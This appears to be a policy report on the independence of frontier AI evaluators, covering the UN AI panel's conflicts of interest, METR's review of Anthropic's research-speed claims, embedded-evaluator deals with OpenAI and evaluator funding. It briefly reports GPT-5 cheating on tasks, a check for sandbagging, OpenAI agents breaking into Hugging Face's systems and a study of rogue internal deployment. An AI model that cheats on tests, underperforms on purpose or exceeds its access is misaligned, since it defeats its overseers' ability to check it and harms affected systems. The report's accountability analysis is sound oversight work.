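Companies' private estimates of risk would be the most informative evidence, but they are hard to get. The tobacco companies' files became public only because courts forced the companies to hand them over. Lobbying records are easier to get but harder to interpret, because a company can fear a danger and still oppose a badly drafted law against it. A delayed release is also ambiguous evidence of concern if the delay makes headlines, because the company may benefit from the publicity. Survey experiments can test whether reading about extinction makes people worry less about discrimination, but not whether it changes what legislators do.

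The accounts can also all be partly true. Some companies may be sincere and others not, and a single developer could exaggerate what AI in general might do in ten years while playing down what its current model does. Birhane and colleagues list both "hyping technologies" and "undermining risks/harms" among their mechanisms. Specific statements about a particular model matter most to a regulator, because outsiders with enough access can check them. A company's general warning about the future of AI is weak evidence that it reports its safety tests candidly.

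### Conflicts of interest on the UN's AI panel

Governments that don't want to take the companies' word can ask a panel of scientists, but the scientists may have ties to industry too. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, with Bengio as one of two co-chairs. Members have to disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict, according to the UN's *FAQ*, and the UN does not review or approve their findings. (The panel is separate from the AI for Good Global Commission, another UN-convened body, whose members include the head of Amazon, as Common Dreams reported.)

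Interests disclosed to the UN are not necessarily made public. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel's preliminary report, issued in July 2026, contained no declarations of members' interests. The report named its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but did not give the amounts or conditions of their funding. By comparison, the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps its scientists' declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

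Part of the problem dates from the panel's founding. Governments could not agree on detailed principles, and the founding resolution did not establish how the panel would set its rules of procedure, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. At the climate panel, all member states meet to decide such rules, including those on conflicts of interest.

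Tucker and colleagues stressed that missing declarations are "not evidence of capture". They were also concerned that the panel's report relied heavily on developers' figures for what AI can do, despite warning that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. This problem would remain even if no panel member had ties to industry. Tucker and colleagues also noted that the report gave most prominence to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, as some of the panel's best-known members do in their own research, and did not explain how it had ranked its topics. Separately, Salvaggio (2026) argued in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the report's definition of AI leaves out the people who build it.

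On 21 September the panel published its critical brief about OpenAI's agents. Four days later the British outlet Byline Times published an investigation by the journalist Nafeez Ahmed. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies it had assessed, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

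It is unclear which way such ties would push the panel. A donor with money in an AI company might prefer a lenient panel, and the brief on OpenAI was not lenient. But if Kayser-Bril is right, a panel that focuses on loss of control helps the industry even when it criticises a company by name.

The critics also have donors. Organisations linked to Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, support Birhane's laboratory and have given grants to Tech Policy Press, which published the articles by Salvaggio and by Tucker and colleagues. Dignum served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, and disclosed this in the article. Evidently, people who share a donor can disagree about the panel, so listing ties can't replace assessing the work.

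Deciding what to do about an industry tie is harder than deciding whether to publish it. Tucker and colleagues want full public declarations, a standing committee on conflicts, and rules on when a member must step aside. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) took a stricter position on a different body, the scientific panel that advises on the EU's AI Act. In *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, ICCL argues that AI companies have put so much money into universities and think tanks that the European Commission cannot manage the resulting conflicts. It also warns that companies could challenge decisions in court if the panel is not impartial.

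Excluding everyone with a tie could leave few leading experts. In the study of social media research, only about a fifth of authors had ties, but almost all of those with six or more articles in the leading journals did. Requiring members to step aside only from topics related to their ties would lose less expertise. Someone with a stake in OpenAI could still help write about AI in languages with few speakers, but would take no part in a brief on OpenAI's agents. But outsiders cannot tell who should have stepped aside unless the panel publishes its members' declarations.

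## Frontier developers' safety claims compared with outside findings

A developer's private estimates of danger are the best check on its public ones. In 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let METR read some of its private estimates in an unpublished version of its latest risk report. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, took no payment from Anthropic for the work but used free access to the company's models.

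### Anthropic's account of its own research speed

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers the period up to 15 July. One section deals with AI that automates research, including research on AI. If each model helps to build the next, progress could become too fast for the people who are supposed to check it.

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold meant to give early warning of this. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that Anthropic can meet it in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for AI abilities to improve twice as fast, so that one year brings as much progress as two used to. AI, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and progress must seem likely to accelerate further.

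In the public version of the report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less definite in private. Its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

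METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied progress 1.97 times as fast as before. METR thought Anthropic would have informed readers better by describing the pace as roughly double.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) of 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic "had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". The two judgements are compatible, because an early warning should come before the danger is high. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold. METR was therefore objecting mainly to how Anthropic had described a very close judgement.

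"Faster research" can also mean several things, as Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress depends on researchers' ideas and on computing power, and researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter equally for finding improvements, researchers must work four times as fast to find them at twice the rate. Cotra estimates that doubling the rate of overall progress would require researchers to work four to nine times as fast, and perhaps ten times by now, because the easiest improvements come first.

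Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own speed-up from AI at about 12 times, though METR has found that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic also stated that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from this that AI had more than doubled researchers' output, but others at METR disagree.

A company could thus describe the same few months as eight times the code, 12 times the productivity or almost twice the progress. Anthropic bases its threshold on progress, which gives the smallest number but is the most relevant to safety because it measures how quickly the models are becoming more capable.

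### METR's measurements and the redactions

METR published a second document that day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, in which it tried to measure the acceleration directly. Over eleven weeks, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing.

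The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results, which compare the pace of improvement since October 2025 with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
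|---|---|
| Main estimate from test scores | 1.9 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range when METR analysed the scores in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Estimate including other developers' models | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The figure drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers. METR's possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident the change did not come from faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models. Lorica also notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the pace may differ for messier work.

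The range is wide enough that critics can frame the result as easily as the company can. The summary of an Associated Press story on ABC News, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), described Anthropic without qualification as developing its systems "twice as quickly as last year".

Readers cannot check METR's overall judgement against all of the evidence behind it. METR wrote that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material included forecasts for future models. METR could not clearly describe some of the redactions without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

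Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions is plausible, because details of which research methods are working would help its competitors. Anyone who fears a race to build dangerous AI should want to avoid that too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wished there had been fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary for getting the report at all. However, a company could give the same reason for withholding almost any embarrassing figure about its research, and outsiders have to rely on METR to know what is missing.

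A few weeks earlier, three METR researchers had reviewed the misalignment section of the same risk report, which covers AI systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted that review but did neither, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). This fits the explanation that Anthropic was protecting research secrets, although the earlier review was also lighter and relied only on the internal risk report.

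Secrecy is a less convincing explanation for the August wording. Saying that the pace might already have doubled would not have given competitors a research method to copy. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's November review, but it let METR publish the 1.97 figure and the view that the threshold might have been crossed. The information may have become less sensitive in those three months, but Anthropic could probably have expressed the same doubt in August.

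### What Anthropic disclosed before and after

As Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it revised what it told investors about the threshold. Zinner compared three versions of its prospectus. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress.

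The day before that announcement, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, because the system card was about a single model and the announcement was about where the company's research is heading. But someone who read only the system card would not have known that Anthropic was about to declare the threshold met.

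Investors can sue over a misleading omission in a prospectus, so a company has a stronger legal reason to be candid there than in a voluntary risk report. The change may also reflect new evidence. It does not prove the August assessment was wrong, because Anthropic based its November decision on forecasts and several more months of work.

METR had already criticised Anthropic's evidence in May, when it reviewed the equivalent section of the company's February risk report (METR, 2026). Anthropic had argued there that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its staff and had counted a missing answer as a negative one when summarising the results. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone, but it accepted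 the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests. At the time, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

Anthropic has also volunteered bad news. In the August report, it raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It also disclosed an eleven-month lapse in its safeguards, which The Next Web covered in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) was glad the company had revealed so much without having to, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

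### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it stated in the system card that the model had not reached the company's "high" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR had tested GPT-5 before release and reached a compatible conclusion. It estimated that GPT-5 could complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person about two hours and 17 minutes, a capability well short of automating AI research.

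GPT-5 could have appeared safer than it was by deliberately doing badly on the tests. METR used another AI system to review GPT-5's written reasoning and concluded that the model probably had not done this (*Progress Report*, 2025). The review also found many cases of GPT-5 cheating on tasks.

METR also sent OpenAI a checklist of questions, and the answers made it more confident that its results were not misleading. But METR had to take OpenAI's word for some of what it relied on, so its agreement with OpenAI's claims was only partly independent. An evaluator that works only with a finished model can hardly avoid this. For example, usually only the company knows whether it has trained a model in a way that makes the model's reasoning untrustworthy.

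Google DeepMind has published a much shorter answer to the question that METR investigated at Anthropic. Its safety framework sets separate "critical capability levels" (CCLs) for AI that automates AI research and AI that accelerates it. The model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both as "CCL not reached", as quoted by the forecasting company FutureSearch, which put the chance that Google DeepMind would report crossing such a level by the end of 2027 at about 30 percent. That forecast is about what the company will report, which may differ from what its models can do.

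The nearest outside check is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta took part in this pilot study of "rogue deployment", in which AI agents inside a company would operate without its permission. METR stated that, beyond the cases noted in the report, the four companies had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. Giving evaluators access therefore need not lead to heavy redaction, although a study of research speed may involve more valuable secrets.

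However, the pilot does not test the verdict on Gemini 4 Argon, because it covered a different danger and its assessment period ended on 16 March. Anthropic later gave METR access that METR called unprecedented, which implies that METR did not have comparable access at Google. Google DeepMind may well be right that its models have not reached either level, but outsiders have far less evidence to check that claim against.

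Ranking the three companies by how many discrepancies outsiders have found is risky. METR could contradict Anthropic's public wording only because Anthropic had shown it the private version, and evaluators could not find such a discrepancy at a developer that showed them nothing.

### Company responses to outside findings

When evaluators find a problem, the company still has to fix it. For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public evidence of such fixes. They collected 449 reports on frontier AI published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings.

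Many of these were not warnings about a particular product. The researchers kept 211 adverse findings that came from actual tests or data, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described a potential safety hazard under the developers' own frameworks. Of these, 179 also met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk.

For each of the 179 findings, they looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company had to have publicly documented the response and explicitly attributed it to the finding. They found such a response to 25 findings and none to the other 154 (86 percent).

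The definition of a response is strict. Suppose an evaluator discovers that a model will explain how to make a toxin if the user asks in an obscure language. The researchers count the finding as having no response if the company retrains the model without telling anyone, announces a better filter without mentioning the evaluator, or replies only that it takes safety seriously.

The 86 percent therefore measures missing public records, and the share of problems that companies ignored could be much lower. Companies have some decent reasons not to publish their responses. Describing a fix can show attackers where to look for the next weakness, and several findings may lead to one general improvement that a company can't attribute to any single finding. A company may also have concluded, rightly or wrongly, that the evaluator was mistaken. However, the count doesn't show whether the 25 documented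 responses worked.

Repeating the original tests on later versions of the models could narrow this down. If the problem is gone, the company probably acted on it, though a general improvement in the model might have removed it by accident. If the problem remains, the company's silence would look much worse. Researchers studying unpublished drug trials could consult the FDA's files, but no public authority holds similar records of what AI companies did after each finding.

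Casper and colleagues documented some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action. They recommend formal procedures for access, response and follow-up, like those in industries such as food, transport and finance. Casper, the lead author, has a public position on how to improve outside scrutiny, having signed an open letter calling for embedded evaluators. Readers can allow for this by checking how the paper defines a response, because the headline figure largely depends on that definition.

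### What developers promise in their safety frameworks

Evaluators can hold a company to its own rules only if those rules are clear. In December 2025, researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI published scores for the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*). Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

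A hypothetical company that copied the best of the 12 companies' practices on each criterion would have scored 51 percent.

| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance, such as audits and who decides | 20% | 75% |

The largest gap is in governance, and companies could probably close much of it without new science, since other industries already have risk officers and internal audits. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. All 12 scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, and most scored near zero on commitments to look for unforeseen dangers.

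Stelling and colleagues also found that companies often attached phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to important steps like pausing development. This wording makes sense when nobody knows what future models will be able to do, but it makes a promise nearly impossible to break. California's SB-53 can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, which gives cautious company lawyers another reason to keep the wording vague.

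The scores measure written commitments, and a company may be more or less careful in practice than its document suggests. The researchers checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and acknowledged that scoring involved judgement. One of them, Siméon Campos, was the lead author of the earlier paper that proposed the benchmark, so it was partly their own. Low scores were to be expected because the researchers compared a young industry with ones that have had decades of practice.

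Frameworks also change, so the scores quickly go out of date. A new version of Anthropic's policy took effect in July 2026, with a revised threshold for the automation of AI research. Anthropic listed the change in its August risk report. Stelling and colleagues had complained that without such records, outsiders struggle to tell a reasonable update from a weakened commitment. Anthropic had the best score of the 12, but METR later criticised its public wording. A relatively detailed framework gives outsiders something to check, but it doesn't guarantee that the company will report candidly against it.

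### Telling the explanations apart

A gap between what a developer publishes and what outsiders find has at least four possible explanations. The company may be withholding evidence because it is unfavourable (selective disclosure), framing accurate results too favourably, or keeping information secret for a good reason. The evidence may also be so uncertain that honest people describe it differently.

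| Gap | Best-supported explanation | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public and private wording on whether the pace had doubled | Framing | Whether anyone intended to mislead |
| Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold by July | Honest uncertainty | Which side of the line it was on |
| The evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment | Justified secrecy, at least in part | Whether the redactions also hid unfavourable evidence |
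| The missing survey answer that Anthropic counted as negative | Error or framing | Which of the two it was |
| The 154 findings without a documented response | None | Whether the companies fixed the problems |

Framing is the easiest to identify because it leaves two texts to compare. The public statement about the factor of 2 accurately gave Anthropic's best guess but left out a doubt the company had written down, so it fits the definition of framing whatever the motive. Somebody may simply have shortened a complicated paragraph. To find out, an investigator would need drafts and emails like those that revealed how Boeing's staff decided to describe MCAS.

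Outsiders can also recognise honest uncertainty fairly easily if they see the same evidence as the company. METR reported that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to read it. METR had no product to protect, so commercial interest probably doesn't explain its doubts. But a company can be honestly uncertain and still choose the most convenient way to describe its uncertainty, as Anthropic seems to have done in August.

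Selective disclosure and justified secrecy are much harder to tell apart, because a single redaction can both protect a trade secret and spare the company embarrassment. Readers can't tell the difference from the stated reason, since a company would give the same reason in either case. It would help to know whether the hidden evidence is systematically worse for the company than the published evidence. Turner and colleagues showed this kind of pattern in antidepressant research, where failed trials were far less likely to be published.

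An evaluator with both the redacted and unredacted versions of a safety report could test whether the redacted evidence is more worrying than the rest, without revealing any secrets. It could grade each piece of evidence by how worrying it is, then publish only the average grade for each group. METR received both redacted and unredacted drafts from Anthropic for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The grading would take judgement, and a company might object that even an average reveals something. But if the redacted evidence were no more worrying than the rest, the company would have a much better defence of its redactions than its own assurance.

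## Independent evaluation of frontier AI developers

METR took no payment for its assessment of Anthropic's research speed, but Anthropic still decided what METR could see and how much of the evidence it could publish. An evaluator's independence therefore depends on more than money. At least six questions matter:

1. Who selects the evaluator?
2. Who pays it?
3. What may it see?
4. What may it publish?
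5. Can the developer drop it, or decline to invite it back?
6. Who has to act on its findings?

An evaluator needs both access to a developer's systems and independence from the developer, and having one doesn't make up for lacking the other. A university researcher who tests a chatbot at home can publish without anyone's permission, but sees only what any customer sees. Boeing's authorized representatives had the opposite problem, because they had inside knowledge of the 737 MAX but were paid by Boeing.

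### Pledges to embed evaluators

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the behaviour of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Some dangers also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it sells evaluations and wants to be an embedded evaluator. The point about timing is still sound, because a test just before release comes too late to stop harm that a model does inside the company before then.

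After details of the break-in came out, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, as Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Elon Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also called for embedded evaluators that week.

Six days after Altman's pledge, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published an open letter on how to make such arrangements credible. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has more than 100 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They set five conditions:

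1. AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators or have other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on the findings.
2. Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them disagree in public.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and should be able to speak directly to the company's board.
4. Evaluators need protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that would survive an unflattering report.
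5. They should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff.

Some signatories run organisations that would get more work if companies agreed. One signatory is the chief executive of Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to the lab's *Governance* page. Other signatories, such as the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, signed as academics.

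### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, announced that leading AI companies had signed a voluntary agreement on safety standards. Trump called it "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said the agreement would involve internal risk reviews and outside auditors.

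The accord had no dates until December, when the White House published commitments by SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| By | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own model safety team, appoint an outside auditor, and publish a timetable for technical safety controls |
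| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls, and try to have independent board members meet to check compliance |

The commitments remain voluntary, and Stan points out that they set no date by which the auditors must finish. The wording also leaves most of the six questions open. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on 31 December with a firm that will examine only released models and report only to management.

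Calling an organization an "auditor" doesn't establish that it provides meaningful oversight. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Companies such as the defence contractor Booz Allen evaluate AI systems for clients, but a client's questions may have little to do with public safety.

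### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will examine one very large training run and can set its own priorities within it. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thought this arrangement looked much like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but it would be a weak outside check on OpenAI's claims.

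Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December. Its terms, given in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, can be compared directly with the open letter.

| Question | What the letter's signatories want | Transluce's agreement with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects? | The company, from organisations that meet the conditions | OpenAI, which also approves each member of the team |
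| Who pays? | Nobody whose payment depends on the findings | No fee, but OpenAI provides computing power, devices and workspace |
| What may it see? | Whatever comparable senior staff can see | A handful of models and selected records; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| What may it publish? | Findings and evidence, after limited redactions | Findings about released models, after redactions |
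| Can the company drop it? | Not as retaliation for reasonable work | The pilot ends after six weeks; both sides intend a fuller assessment in early 2027 |
| Who must act? | No specific duty, but direct contact with the board | No specific duty, but a board committee gets the full findings |

The redaction terms differ more than the table suggests. The signatories would let a company remove material only for a limited time, to protect interests such as trade secrets, privacy and security, whereas OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property "and other non-public information". Evaluators are embedded to gain access to non-public information, so nearly everything they learn falls into that category. Transluce keeps editorial control and can state publicly whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. It will also report what extra access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

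The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Suppose the released models behave well but an internal one deceives its users. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would receive the full findings, but the public report could cover only the released models. Even an accurate report would then give readers too favourable a picture of the company. The contract makes publication selective, as it was when drug companies withheld failed trials, but Transluce disclosed the restriction before it started and the drug companies did not.

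Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, forbid OpenAI to request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo would have to find records of this or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could disclose the refusal and how that limited its conclusions. The rule gives OpenAI a say over evidence that may exist only in its employees' memories. There is still a reasonable case for it, because engineers can be wrong and may talk more freely if nobody will quote them.

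OpenAI also approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. If another employee contacts the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who wants to report a problem discreetly would probably not go to Apollo. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

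The arrangements fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce wrote that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion, but was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily let in credible evaluators. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which asks for much less than Altman had promised.

OpenAI published principles for outside assessors in September. One is that the company should have time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. This delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but harder to justify when an assessor finds that a safety claim was exaggerated, because the company can correct the claim the same day.

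The planned follow-up puts Transluce in an awkward position because Transluce will be writing up the pilot at about the time OpenAI decides how much access to give it in 2027. Transluce may ignore this completely, but an evaluator in its position could soften a report to protect its access, even if the company made no threats.

### AEF-1 and its critics

The Forum had already published AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, in December 2025. It sets minimum conditions on matters such as access, control and conflicts of interest, and includes a checklist that evaluators can fill in and publish with their results. METR used it for its *Frontier Risk Report*, and Transluce will use it to document the terms of its OpenAI pilot.

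Joe Bak-Coleman, who led the studies of industry ties in social media research, thinks the standard makes evaluators look more independent than they are. Bak-Coleman's post *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. A second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), examines the standard for loopholes.

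The clearest gap in the checklist concerns recent employment. The relevant question covers only whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors", so somebody who left OpenAI last month can truthfully answer no. By contrast, the journal *PNAS* counts interests from the 48 months before submission. Bak-Coleman found that a former OpenAI employee had worked on the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, and that the report's checklist did not mention this.

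A broader clause requires evaluators to disclose "potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation", which would seem to include a recent job at the company. But the standard lets evaluators decide whether such a job is relevant. Pesticide companies claimed similar discretion over which studies to give European regulators.

The checklist also does not cover job talks. One evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic, but the checklist correctly recorded that nobody worked for both organizations. Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from the assessment, as other readers could, only because METR disclosed more than the checklist question required.

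The complaint about donors is partly right. Under AEF-1, the company whose system is being evaluated must not have "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". This clause would not rule out a donation from someone with a large stake in that company, because the donor is not the company. It also does not cover control by a competitor, although another clause requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's shareholding. For example, Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not stop the assessment. The general clause on conflicts might cover donors' investments, but a specific question about them would be much harder to overlook.

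Fear of losing access is the most serious of Bak-Coleman's objections and the hardest for any standard to fix. Disclosing that it hopes to be invited back doesn't remove an evaluator's reason to please the company. AEF-1 applies to evaluators, but only a developer or a government can guarantee future access. The open letter's signatories asked companies for protection against retaliation, but they can't enforce it, and a company that declines to renew a six-week pilot doesn't have to give a reason.

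A few extra lines would close most of these gaps. Bak-Coleman's stronger claim, that the standard disguises "clearly captured evaluations", needs evidence about the evaluations themselves, because ties and loopholes show only that evaluators could be too lenient. METR's assessment of Anthropic is some evidence against the claim, since METR contradicted the company's public wording shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public. But it is only one case, and outsiders rarely learn when an evaluator has softened a finding.

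### How evaluators get their money

Three of the evaluators working with OpenAI have published rules on funding, and they have made quite different choices.

| Evaluator | Main source of money | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Generally charges clients the market rate | No fees that depend on the outcome; no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates |
| METR | Donations, plus a small contract with the European AI Office | No money from AI companies or from donors employed by frontier developers |
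| Transluce | In 2025, 38 percent from employees of OpenAI and Anthropic | No funding that gives the donor editorial control; discloses any paid evaluations |

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay, as in larger industries. Apollo bars staff with a financial interest in a company from working on its evaluation. These rules prevent the crudest bias, in which a good result earns a bigger fee. But a client can still take its next contract elsewhere, and the history of bond ratings suggests that the risk of losing a client can also bias results.

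According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 6 percent of its 2025 revenue came from OpenAI employees and 32 percent from Anthropic employees. These were unrestricted donations from the employees' personal wealth, not from the companies. As of November 2026, Transluce had done no paid evaluations, though its policy allows them.

It is unclear which way these donations would push Transluce. People who work at Anthropic may give money to an evaluator because they want their own employer to face more scrutiny. Many of them presumably also own Anthropic shares, and Transluce is now assessing Anthropic's main rival. If the money has any influence, it might make Transluce harsher towards OpenAI. Transluce counts donors as developer employees only if they worked at a developer when they gave the money. A founder who had left with valuable shares would not count, so the 38 percent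 may understate how much came from people with a financial stake in AI companies.

METR is stricter about money and refuses donations made by frontier developers' employees or at their direction. Its policy was once looser. Barnes, who heads METR, wrote in an undated post in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to such donations if they came to less than half of its funding and did not come from senior decision-makers. Barnes added that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

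METR still accepts "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models for its evaluations, research and engineering. More donations could replace this subsidy if a company withdrew it, but not permission to test unreleased models, which no evaluator can buy on the open market. Refusing company money therefore prevents a developer from punishing METR by cutting its funding, but the developer can still deny it access to unreleased models, which is a more powerful punishment.

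### The shortage of qualified people

Defenders of the existing evaluators reply that the field is too small to exclude everyone with a tie to an AI company. AI companies and safety officials told Axios that researchers in this area have always been a close-knit group and that people from frontier companies are well suited to evaluating models (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). One lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR told Axios that he joined after the investigation had finished.

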